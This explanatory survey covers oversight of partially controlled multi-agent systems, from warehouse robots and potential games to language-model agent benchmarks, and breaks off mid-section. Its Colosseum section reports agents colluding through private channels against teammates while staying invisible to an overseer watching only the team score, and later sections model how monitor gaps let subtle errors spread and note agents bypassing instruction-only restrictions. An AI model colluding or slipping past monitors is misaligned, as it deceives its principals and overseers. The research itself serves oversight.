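# Overseeing multi-agent AI systems under partial central control

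## What it means to oversee agents one only partly controls

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs, called agents, that share an environment and each choose their own actions. Someone is usually responsible for what the group does, such as the owner of a building where robots work or a company whose software splits a job among several AI models. The overseer is the person, organisation or program that monitors the group and may intervene. Overseeing is harder when the overseer directs only some of the agents and has to work alongside others that serve other people.

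The standard example comes from *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996). A designer's robots use and maintain a warehouse, and other firms' robots come in to fetch equipment. To keep the robots out of one another's way, the designer sets traffic rules and requires each robot to put every tool back in its storage place after use. The designer's own robots are programmed to comply, the visitors comply too, and the warehouse runs well. Then a new firm arrives. Its designer, whose bosses want better performance, programs a robot to skip returning tools. That robot finishes sooner, but other robots fail at their tasks because the tool is missing.

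The warehouse designer's own robots are controlled agents, whose behaviour the overseer sets directly. The visitors are uncontrolled agents, whose behaviour the overseer can influence but not set. Each robot acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose business it does, and the visitors' principals are other firms. The robot that leaves tools lying about is not faulty. It raises its local payoff, the score an individual agent tries to improve, at the expense of the system objective, the overseer's measure of how well the whole group does. This problem can arise even if the machines are not clever. Brafman and Tennenholtz remark that it is enough for their designers to look after their own interests and disregard everyone else's.

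Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate the conflict with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. If both agents keep the rule, each scores 2. If one breaks it, the breaker scores 10 and the other −10, and if both break it, each scores −5. Whatever the other agent does, an agent scores higher by breaking the rule (10 against 2, or −5 against −10). Yet the two scores sum to 4 when both comply, 0 when one does and −10 when neither does. Brafman and Tennenholtz judge the system by this total, and call a combination of actions efficient when its total is as high as possible. They add that summing scores across agents is in general "a dangerous practice", though defensible in their model. An overseer may well care about something else, such as orders shipped or collisions avoided, which may be even less related to the agents' scores.

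The rules themselves create part of the opening. A newcomer who knows that everyone else will give way at crossings can plan on it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz took their central distinction from engineers who study discrete-event systems, which change state through separate events such as a machine starting or failing. These engineers divide events into those that a designer can control directly and those that the designer cannot. In their 1996 paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz applied this division to agents and named the result "partially controlled multi-agent systems". The designer of such a system must make all the agents behave acceptably by designing only some of them. Unlike a mechanical failure, an uncontrolled agent pursues a payoff or learns from one, and an overseer can use this to influence it, for instance through penalties or teaching.

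### Degrees of hold

In practice, control over agents comes in degrees. The Robotics Middleware Framework (RMF) is open software that lets robots from different manufacturers share corridors, doors and lifts. Open Robotics, which publishes the RMF documentation, expects such mixed fleets to become normal in all large buildings and calls them an open problem. Its *RMF Core Overview* sorts fleets by how much control each fleet's own management software gives RMF. With "Full Control", RMF chooses every robot's path and, according to *Mobile Robot Fleet Integration*, can interrupt that path at any time and substitute another. With "Traffic Light", RMF receives each robot's status and can pause or resume the robot. With "Read Only", RMF receives the robots' current locations and planned movements but cannot command them. *Read-only Fleet Integration* says this category exists mainly for older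 systems whose makers did not foresee that a third party might give orders. A fleet with no interface is incompatible with RMF.

Where a fleet falls on this scale depends partly on its manufacturer. In Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, one of the developers recalled getting very little information from some manufacturers, either for technical reasons or because they were unwilling to share more.

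According to RMF's documentation, a shared space may hold at most one Read Only fleet, and preferably none. Other fleets can plan around one fleet that never gives way, but with two, Open Robotics considers deadlock or conflict over resources nearly impossible to avoid. The harm done by an agent the overseer cannot command therefore depends on how many of its neighbours can adapt to it, so an overseer learns rather little from the number of uncontrolled agents alone.

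An overseer has the most control over an agent when it can set the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It has less control when it can set only the agent's permissions, such as which doors open for it or whether it may proceed. It has less still when it can change only the agent's surroundings and incentives, including the behaviour of the controlled agents that the agent meets. With the least control, the overseer can only watch. RMF's categories include nothing between pausing a robot and watching it. Brafman and Tennenholtz studied that intermediate case, where the overseer cannot stop the other firm's robot but can change what that robot finds on the floor. Even an overseer that sets an agent's policy controls only the agent's choices, not their results. As Brafman and Tennenholtz point out, a robot can run the designer's program faithfully and still not get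 where a move-forward command should take it.

### Language-model agents

Much of the current interest in the problem concerns software agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A chatbot replies to text with text, while an agent uses the same kind of model to carry out a task. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it judges the task complete. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an agent as the model, instructions in ordinary language, memory, tools, and protocols for exchanging messages, with access controls and activity logs around them. One agent can also call another much as it would call a tool.

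That last possibility gives rise to orchestrators, which are agents that divide a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and collect their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent (the orchestrator) plans how to answer a user's question and starts several sub-agents, typically three to five at a time. Each searches a different aspect of the question and returns condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further or write the answer. On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

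Control over such agents is also a matter of degree, even when they are the overseer's own. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which its tools and permissions determine, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. For example, an agent might choose which files to read when diagnosing a fault but be unable to change any of them. The overseer has firmer control over an agent's permissions than over its autonomy. In its advice on one open-source assistant, IMDA recommends building requirements for human approval into the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a restriction that exists only in its instructions. An operator who writes an agent's instructions therefore has less control over its behavior than a programmer who fixes a robot's route has over the robot's.

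### Formal authority and effective control

Anthropic owned every agent in its research system and wrote the instructions for all of them, but the system still surprised its builders. Early versions started fifty sub-agents for simple questions or let agents distract one another with updates. When the lead agent passed on a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter what the sub-agents did. In the June 2025 design, the lead agent also had to wait for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them while they ran. Anthropic described this as a simplification that it expected to drop later, although coordination would then be harder, so the restriction was a design choice rather than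 a fixed limit of the technology.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. They list overload, the urgency of decisions and having several superiors among the factors that affect how much real authority subordinates hold. They were writing about firms, and software agents are not employees with careers, but the point about information applies easily to agents. A lead agent that receives only condensed findings has to rely on what its sub-agents chose to include, and the human operator is one step further from the original information.

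Partial control usually arises because other people own some of the agents. It can also arise inside a single company, which may own every agent in a system and still not direct what they do together.

### Oversight as a loop

An overseer observes the agents, judges what it sees, acts, and then observes again to find out what the action did. The American military theorist John Boyd's well-known version of this loop consists of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize the common "levels of autonomy", which grade a system by whether a human is inside or outside the loop, for neglecting orientation, where Boyd placed almost all the complexity. In the warehouse, the owner can easily notice an empty tool rack, but still has to work out whether a visitor ignored the rule, a robot broke down on the way back, or the rack is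 too small. Each explanation calls for a different response.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish oversight from control, which regulations often use interchangeably. They define control as operational measures that work before or during an action to prevent failure, such as a speed limit in a robot's program. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of policy, and involves detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. They conclude that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. An alarm, for example, prevents a collision only if somebody can stop the robot.

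The owner of a partly controlled system may see that another firm's robot is about to block the main aisle but be unable to command it. To affect the outcome, the owner must then act on something it does control, by closing a door, withdrawing an entry permit or sending its own robots another way.

Oversight also depends on noticing failures, which Manheim and Homewood treat as its basic requirement. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee this. Some systems run too fast for human reactions. Others produce work whose effects a reviewer cannot judge in time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models changing code in complex systems, where even the active developers often do not understand what a change will do. A person who merely approves predetermined decisions provides what they call "a veneer of human oversight". Control, in turn, requires a known system and enough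 feedback on the results of earlier actions. A warehouse open to strangers' robots stops being a known system when another stranger's robot arrives.

### Who can reach whom, and who owns what

What an overseer can see and stop depends on the system's topology, the pattern of who can send messages or work to whom. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four patterns among systems of language-model agents. In a centralised system, such as Magentic-One, one agent collects the intermediate results and directs all the others. In a hierarchical system, such as MDAgents, higher agents coordinate specialists on the levels below them. A decentralised or peer-to-peer system, such as DMAS, has no global control, and the agents negotiate plans directly with one another. In a system with a shared message pool, such as MetaGPT, agents read from and write to the pool at different times.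 Designers also mix these patterns, and IMDA adds the sequence, in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input. A central agent gives an overseer an obvious place to look and intervene, and a shared pool at least leaves messages in one place, but a peer-to-peer system offers neither unless somebody builds it in.

Who owns the agents largely determines which means of control an overseer has. When one company runs an orchestrator and its sub-agents, as Anthropic does, the overseer can rewrite any instruction and withdraw any permission. The agents' individual goals may still conflict. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a set amount.

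A platform that hosts its customers' agents is closer to the warehouse. The operator decides who gets an account and what an agent may access, but the customers write the instructions and are the agents' principals.

When a network of agents has many owners, no single party holds permissions for the whole network. For example, one firm's purchasing agent might bargain with another firm's sales agent. Each firm has full authority over its own agents and perhaps none over the agents they deal with. IMDA notes that testing for the range of possible outcomes becomes harder once agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if an organisation cannot inspect how the other side's systems work.

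Most deployments in 2026 still involve a single company, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals that the Cooperative AI Foundation issued that year with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. The funders also see the beginnings of more complex ecosystems, in which different actors deploy agents on shared digital infrastructure. The call's section on oversight, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, warns that many of the important risks are properties of a population of agents. These include cascading failures, capabilities that only the group possesses, and collusion, in which agents coordinate to serve themselves or a shared aim against the interest of their principals or of the system. Checking agents one at a time can miss all of these, because each agent may behave acceptably alone. The foundation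 writes that oversight mechanisms designed for individual agents "may not straightforwardly scale" to large interacting populations. This is a funder's cautious statement of an unsolved problem, not an experimental finding. The foundation wants methods that can detect unsafe behaviour, trace it to particular agents or interactions, and discourage or control it, even when the agents answer to many principals and the overseer sees only part of what passes between them.

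## How each agent's local search shapes the whole system

An agent that cannot see the whole system can still improve its own results through local search. It makes one small change, keeps it if its score rises, and otherwise undoes it and tries another. A delivery robot does this when it tries another corridor and keeps using the faster one. The usual comparison is to a walker in fog who only steps uphill and reaches the top of some hill without learning whether a higher one is nearby.

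In a group, one agent's move changes the scores of the others. A corridor that one robot has found useful may stop being useful once a second robot starts using it. Agents can keep adjusting to each other in this way forever. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The loser of each round would have won by showing the other side, so two agents that search in turn never settle. To predict where a group ends up, an overseer first needs to know whether the agents' searches stop.

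### One hill for everyone

For one large class of situations they do stop. The American economist Robert Rosenthal proved this in 1973 for agents that compete for shared resources such as roads. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later generalised his argument and named the class potential games. A game belongs to it if a single function Φ of everybody's actions satisfies the following equation for every agent i:

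u_i(new action, others) − u_i(old action, others) = Φ(new action, others) − Φ(old action, others)

Here u_i is agent i's payoff, Φ is the potential, and "others" stands for the actions of all the other agents, which stay fixed while agent i changes its own. When any agent changes its action, its gain in payoff equals the rise in Φ, so agents that each seek a higher payoff all increase the same function, even if they don't know it.

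If the agents move one at a time, and each moves only when it gains by doing so, every move raises Φ. The group can never return to an earlier combination of actions, because Φ would have to fall. If the number of combinations is finite, the moves must eventually stop at one where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

Local search can stop at a poor outcome. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new message format. Each earns 1 if both use the old format, 3 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. When both use the old format, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. Their total payoff stays at 2, although 6 is possible. Their interests do not conflict, and either agent's payoff serves as the potential. They are stuck because they would both have to switch at the same time to do better,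 and local search changes only one agent's choice at a time.

### A hundred agents and two routes

A worse problem arises when the agents' local searches together optimize the wrong quantity. The economist Arthur Pigou described such a situation in 1920, and a small version of it can be worked out exactly. A hundred agents each travel from a loading dock to a storage hall. Route A is wide and takes each agent 1 unit of time, however many use it. Route B is short but narrow, and takes each agent n/100 units of time when n agents use it.

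All the agents start on A. The first to try B pays 0.01 instead of 1 and stays there. The second pays 0.02. An agent on A gains by switching whenever (n + 1)/100 is less than 1, so agents keep switching until 99 of them are on B. The last agent would pay 1 on either route and may do as it likes. The total cost to the group is

G(n) = (100 − n) + n²/100,

which comes to 99.01 with 99 agents on B and 100 with all of them there. The best split is 50 on each route, where the total is 75. Had the owner closed route B altogether, everyone would have paid 1 on route A, for a total of 100. The extra route, once everyone has adjusted to it, has bought the group practically nothing. New roads can even do harm. Zhu and Başar recall the Braess paradox in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks* (2024): an added road may increase congestion because each driver picks the best route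 for itself.

Rosenthal's potential explains where the search went. It charges the agents on B as if each had met only those who arrived before it, so that the first pays 0.01, the second 0.02, and so on:

Φ(n) = (100 − n) + (1 + 2 + … + n)/100 = (100 − n) + n(n + 1)/200

When an agent moves from A to B, its own cost changes by (n + 1)/100 − 1, and Φ changes by the same amount. Because each agent moves only to lower its own cost, each move also lowers Φ.

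| Agents on B | Cost to each agent on B | Total cost G | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none there | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 81.25 | 78.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 75 | 62.75 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 81.25 | 53.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99.01 | 50.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 50.50 |

The potential and the total cost both fall as the first 50 agents join B, so an overseer watching only this half of the process would conclude that the agents' self-interest serves the system. After that, the potential keeps falling, but the total cost rises back to its starting value. The eightieth agent to join B lowers its own cost by 0.20 but adds 0.01 to the cost of each of the 79 agents already there, a combined 0.79 that its feedback doesn't include. The total cost therefore rises by 0.59.

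*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) defines the usual measure of such losses, the price of anarchy, as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Here it is 100/75, or 4/3. The paper also uses the stability margin, which adds up what the agents would lose by switching, each on its own, from the equilibrium to their places in the best split, and divides the sum by the cost at equilibrium. With all hundred agents on B, fifty would have to move to A, and each would still have a cost of 1, so the margin is zero. Because these agents would lose nothing by switching, an overseer that can direct even part of the traffic has a chance to improve the outcome.

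### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

If the designer can choose the agents' payoffs, it can replace the hill. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked out how in a theory of what they called collectives, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* sets out. Their remedy is to score each agent by the difference that its presence makes to the system objective:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

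G is the system objective, z is the list of all agents' actions, and "z without i" is that list with agent i removed. The "wonderful life" utility is named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

In the two-route example, an agent on A adds 1 to the total cost. Removing an agent from B changes n²/100 to (n − 1)²/100, so an agent on B bears

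D_i = (2n − 1)/100.

Each agent on route B now counts its own delay, n/100, where n is the number of agents on B, plus 0.01 for each of the n − 1 other agents it slows down. When 49 agents are on B, an agent on A would count a delay of 0.99 if it moved to B, compared with 1 if it stayed, so it switches. When 50 are on B, the next agent would count 1.01, so it stays on A. The search therefore stops with 50 agents on B, which is the best split. For agents that belong to someone else, a toll of (n − 1)/100 on route B would have the same effect.

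Difference payoffs work for any system objective G because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does. When i changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as G does, so G itself becomes the potential. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states that any payoff made of G minus a term independent of the agent is "factored", meaning that the agent cannot raise its own payoff without improving the system objective. But the agents can still settle on a poor local optimum. The two agents that share an outdated message format would keep it under difference payoffs, since the total would still fall if only one switched.

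Alignment of this kind is only one of two properties that a payoff needs. The designer can easily achieve it alone by giving every agent the whole system's score, an arrangement Wolpert and Tumer called a team game. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that an agent in a large team game may be unable to tell how its own action affected G. Suppose 80 agents are on B and one leaves, which by itself would cut the total from 84 to 83.41. If three others join B at the same moment, the total instead rises to 85.24, and an agent scored on the total would reverse a good decision. Under the difference payoff, the same agent's cost falls from 1.59 to 1, whatever the three others do.

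The second property is therefore sensitivity to the agent's own action, which Wolpert and Tumer called learnability. A payoff is more learnable the less it depends on what other agents do, but complete independence from them conflicts with alignment. When 20 agents are on route B, the group benefits if another joins, and when 80 are on it, the group benefits if one leaves. An agent whose payoff ignored the others would choose the same route in both cases and be wrong in one. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that a collective cannot, in general, be both perfectly aligned and perfectly learnable for all its agents. As a compromise, difference payoffs keep full alignment and remove much of the noise. Another version, the "aristocrat" utility, compares the agent's action with its average action instead of with its absence. It is more learnable still, but the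 designer has to work out that average.

All this assumes that someone can write down G and calculate what it would have been without a given agent. That takes a line of algebra in the two-route example, but nobody has a formula for G in a company's customer service. If the score used instead is flawed, agents that search hard for ways to raise it will find and exploit the flaws.

### When everyone moves at once

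The proof that search must stop also assumed that agents move one at a time. If they move simultaneously, the repaired system can behave worse than the selfish one. If all hundred agents start on A under difference payoffs, each sees that its cost on B would be only 0.01, so all of them move. Each then faces a cost of 1.99 on B and sees that its cost on A would be 1, so all of them move back. The group swings between the two routes indefinitely, with a total cost of 100 at each step, even though every payoff is perfectly aligned with the system objective.

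Computer scientists met this difficulty in distributed constraint optimisation problems. Each agent sets the values of its own variables, functions score the combinations of values that neighbouring agents choose, and the group seeks the assignment with the best total score. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2014) describes one widely used method, the distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA). Every agent starts with a random value. In each round, it sends its value to its neighbours, receives theirs, and decides by a partly random rule whether to change its own. In a common form of the rule, an agent that could do better by changing does so with probability p and otherwise keeps its value.

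The random waiting breaks the oscillation. Suppose two neighbouring radio transmitters interfere when they use the same channel, and each can use channel 1 or channel 2. Both start on channel 1. If both always respond to the interference, they both jump to channel 2, then both jump back, and keep interfering. If each responds with probability p, exactly one of them moves with probability 2p(1 − p), which ends the conflict. At p = 1/2 this happens in half of all rounds, and the chance that the conflict outlasts ten rounds is below one in a thousand. At p = 0.9 or p = 0.1 it happens in only 18% of rounds, so responding too often delays the resolution as much as responding too rarely. Random waiting also works on the two routes. If each agent that would gain by moving does so with probability 0.1, the number on B climbs towards 50 and then hovers around it. Even an overshoot of ten agents raises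 the total only from 75 to 76.

Maximum Gain Message (MGM), an alternative to DSA, has neighbours compare their possible gains and lets only the agent with the largest gain move. This restores the one-at-a-time condition within each neighbourhood, so the solution never gets worse, but this requires extra messages. The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) notes that DSA's randomness allows the group to escape from local minima, the poor resting points described above. DSA is still "incomplete", meaning it does not guarantee the best solution.

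Some methods are guaranteed to find the best combination of the agents' choices, but they scale badly. If 16 agents each pick one of three values, an exhaustive search may have to check 3¹⁶ combinations, about 43 million, and each further agent triples the number. Large groups therefore mostly rely on local search, and their overseers have to accept that it may stop at a combination that isn't the best.

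### Language-model agents at the same problems

An agent built on a language model has no payoff formula to maximize. Its operator writes something like "book these meetings with as little disruption as possible", and the model proposes an action, reads other agents' replies, and revises. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of such agents to incomplete, local-search solvers, but this is an analogy, and the theorems above do not apply to these groups. Researchers have instead given such agents tasks whose best solution a program can calculate, because they need that solution to measure the group's performance.

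Simultaneous moves can also leave a group deadlocked. *DPBench* (2026) tests this with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science puzzle. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. The benchmark records how often agents deadlock when they act simultaneously and when they take turns, and compares the models with agents that choose randomly among the legal actions.

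| Agents | Deadlock, acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

None of the five models did better than chance when acting simultaneously, although GPT-5.2's result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The theory of DSA suggests that this is because copies of one model tend to reason their way to the same move in the same situation, whereas agents that move at random break this symmetry by chance. Taking turns removed the problem for three of the models but did not help Claude Opus 4.5, so symmetry cannot be the whole explanation. The samples were small, and the models' developers have since replaced them all with stronger ones.

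An overseer might hope to solve such problems by writing a proven search procedure into the agents' instructions. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026), using networks of 16 agents that could message only their neighbours. In one task, each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours. The easier version had enough colours for every agent to find a free one by looking at its neighbours, and the harder version had only three. Some agents received only the task, while others also received parts of a standard algorithm or the whole algorithm in pseudocode, a program outline written for human readers.

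Agents often did better with part of an algorithm's pseudocode than with all of it. On the easier colouring task, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 1.99 without guidance, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect. The error fell to 0.34 when they were given pseudocode for the algorithm's component steps but not for the procedure that joins them, and to 0.76 with the full pseudocode. On the easier version of a second task, in which agents pair off with neighbours, the full pseudocode raised the error from 1.03 to 2.61. Ordinary code running the same algorithm solved every one of the easier problems, so for the models tested, including an algorithm in the instructions was no substitute for running it as software. However, on the harder version of a third task, the full pseudocode of an exhaustive search produced the lowest error of all, and agents running on a small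 Qwen model hardly responded to guidance of any kind. The study used two small models and one from 2025, so stronger models may well follow a complete procedure more faithfully.

Better search does not help agents that lack the information they need. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five assistants each keep a private calendar of 16 slots and have to book five three-person meetings, one after another. Moving an appointment carries a penalty, and a program with access to all the calendars computes the schedule with the lowest penalty. When the penalty varied from 1 to 3 per appointment, the seven models booked between 77% and 84% of their meetings. Their average penalty above the optimum ranged from 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.49 for GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages cover only booked meetings, so they do not reflect failures to book. The models also worked in mixed teams, so each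 model's score partly reflects its partners.

Sending more messages did not reliably lower the cost. What the messages contained seems to have mattered more. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, compared with 29.2% for the other models. As in the two-route problem, an agent cannot account for the burden it puts on others if they never tell it about that burden. For comparison, Zou and colleagues ran a fixed protocol in which every participant sends its full list of costs to the organiser, who picks the lowest-cost slot. It booked every meeting, with an excess cost of 0.32. The comparison favours the protocol somewhat, because the language-model agents had instructions not to share their cost functions. Still, it shows a drawback of privacy, since an overseer that forbids agents to disclose their costs also takes away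 feedback the group needs.

### Colosseum: measuring which hill the agents climb

The agents in *CalBench* share a goal. *Colosseum*, by Nakamura and colleagues, tests whether some members of a team pursue a different one. It formulates office and hospital tasks as distributed constraint optimisation problems. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer and privately knows how much effort each repair job would take that engineer. The agents discuss the allocation, then each claims one job or none. The team's score rises with the number and urgency of the jobs claimed, and falls with the effort spent and with duplicate claims. The agents are language models, but the score is an explicit formula, so the researchers can calculate the cooperative optimum and what any agent would have scored by acting differently.

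The paper derives several measures from this. Overall regret is the gap between the best possible team score and the actual one. An agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its action while everyone else's stayed the same. If that regret is zero, local search can't find the agent a better action. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive value means that the insiders came closer, on average, to their best available rewards than the outsiders did. Separately, another language model reads the conversations and rates them for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

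The main experiment covered 19 models. In the control condition, all agents talked on one public channel. In the second condition, two randomly chosen agents also received a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. In the third, the researchers told the two to maximise their joint reward. With the private channel alone, coalition advantage rose above the control level for 11 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point for 2. With the instruction, each of these increases occurred in 15 models.

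The figure of 11 out of 19 is close to what tossing a coin for each model would give. In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues found that the private channel had no detectable effect on coalition advantage, which rose by 0.31 averaged over the models (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The channel did raise the collusion rating, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). This rise is modest, since a rating of 2 on the simplest of the three rubrics still denotes coordination that could be normal cooperation. A follow-up with 50 runs of GPT-4.1 Mini found a significant gain in actions as well, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the benefit of an extra channel. It supports a narrower claim, that a private channel changes what agents say to each other more reliably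 than what they do.

Agents that meant to collude were often bad at it. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan together in text and then choose actions that do not serve the plan. Colluding agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct gained no significant advantage even when they acted first, and they did not take better actions that were available. In other runs, colluders who tried to talk their teammates out of the best jobs ended up choosing the same job themselves and incurred the penalty for duplicate claims. At present, weak search limits the damage that misaligned agents of this kind can do, but relying on that is risky while models improve. The one comparison by model size in *Colosseum* is mildly reassuring, as larger models showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

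In the hospital task, a coalition's success depended on which agents it included. Most agents run a department and schedule its patients, while one, the provisioner, distributes scarce supplies among the hospitals. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total. Coalitions of department agents had few ways to do this and mostly failed, with an average regret of 0.20 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions that included the provisioner reduced their own regret to between 0.02 and 0.08 and usually did better than the other agents. Overall regret stayed at the level of a team without colluders, so an overseer that tracked only the system objective would not have detected the collusion.

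## How errors spread between agents, and what the topology changes

Agents that search locally depend on feedback, and in a group of language-model agents much of it is text that other agents wrote. Suppose one agent misreads a delivery date, a second plans a shipment around the wrong date, and a third books a lorry to fit the plan. When the first agent later sees the booking, it seems to confirm the wrong date. This is reinforcing feedback, which makes a deviation larger. If the haulier's booking system instead rejects the date because it has already passed, and the agents look up the right one, the feedback is damping because it makes the deviation smaller.

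*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcing feedback can make a group of models fail even if each behaves well alone. Repeated paraphrasing can gradually change what a term means. Agents may also treat the text they receive as authoritative, and so pass on any bias or instruction it contains. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

Suppose three agents answer a question with two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each agent is right 80% of the time. If all three reach the same answer independently, it has a 98.5% chance of being correct. If two of them copied it from the third, the chance is still only 80%. An orchestrator that sees three matching reports cannot tell whether the agents worked independently or copied.

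Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how far shared information can mislead a group of agents. In its experiments, four agents running on the same model discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that showed the other was better were each known to only one agent. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so most of these groups must have followed the facts they all knew.

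Agents can also trust a bad source too much. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line, fell to 62%. The groups of four had the opposite problem, giving too little weight to a lone member who was well informed. Making all agents more sceptical would therefore help with the scouts but make the group decisions worse.

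### A model of copied errors

The same arithmetic that describes epidemics gives a rough idea of how errors accumulate. Suppose each agent that holds an error passes it on, on average, to R further agents. One original error produces R copies, these produce R² more, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1.

The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the total has no limit. At R = 1.5, the expected total passes 170 after ten rounds of copying, and it keeps growing until something stops it, such as a deadline or a shortage of agents that don't yet have the error.

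Now add a monitor, a program or person that inspects messages. If it checks a share s of them and catches an error in a checked message with probability d, it stops a fraction sd of the copies, and R becomes R(1 − sd). With R = 1.5, s = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the new value is

1.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9.

A monitor that reads half the messages and misses a fifth of the errors in them thus reduces unlimited growth to an expected total of 10. In this example, it has to stop more than a third of the copies to bring R below 1. Small changes in coverage have a large effect near that point. If the monitor reads 60% of messages, the expected total falls to about 4.5. If it reads 40%, R is 1.02 and the error grows again.

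Individual errors can differ widely from these averages. If the number of agents that copy an error follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, about 41% of errors are never copied when R is 0.9, and a few long cascades account for much of the average total of 10. When R is 1.5, about 42% of errors still die out by chance, so an overseer that has watched a few errors disappear cannot conclude that its system is safe.

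The assumption that all errors are equally easy to catch is more misleading. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the monitor catches all of the obvious errors it checks but only 60% of the subtle ones. The average catch rate is still 0.8, but R for the subtle errors is 1.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.05, so they keep spreading. The formula also leaves out monitors' false alarms and the blind spots they share with the agents they watch.

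The model leaves out other things too. A real group is finite, and an agent cannot adopt the same error twice. Agents may adopt a claim only after enough others hold it, as happens when a group switches to a new convention. They may also correct each other. Some errors, such as a wrong price, can matter far more than others, such as a wrong font.

Finally, agents can make the same mistake without copying it from each other. Anthropic started 30 agents on one software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, many agents running on it will make that mistake simultaneously, even if R is zero.

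### One faulty agent in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) put one faulty agent into existing multi-agent systems and found that chains of agents did worst. The model above suggests that a chain is safe. Each agent hands its work to one other, so R cannot exceed 1, and an error in a chain of five reaches at most five agents. If five agents all hear one another, a single message reaches four of them at once.

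The researchers tested six systems, two for each of three structures. In the linear systems, work passes down a chain. In the flat systems, agents talk to one another as equals. In the hierarchical systems, a higher agent sits above others that exchange messages. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating, and judging which of two texts was better. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. They did not tell the other agents.

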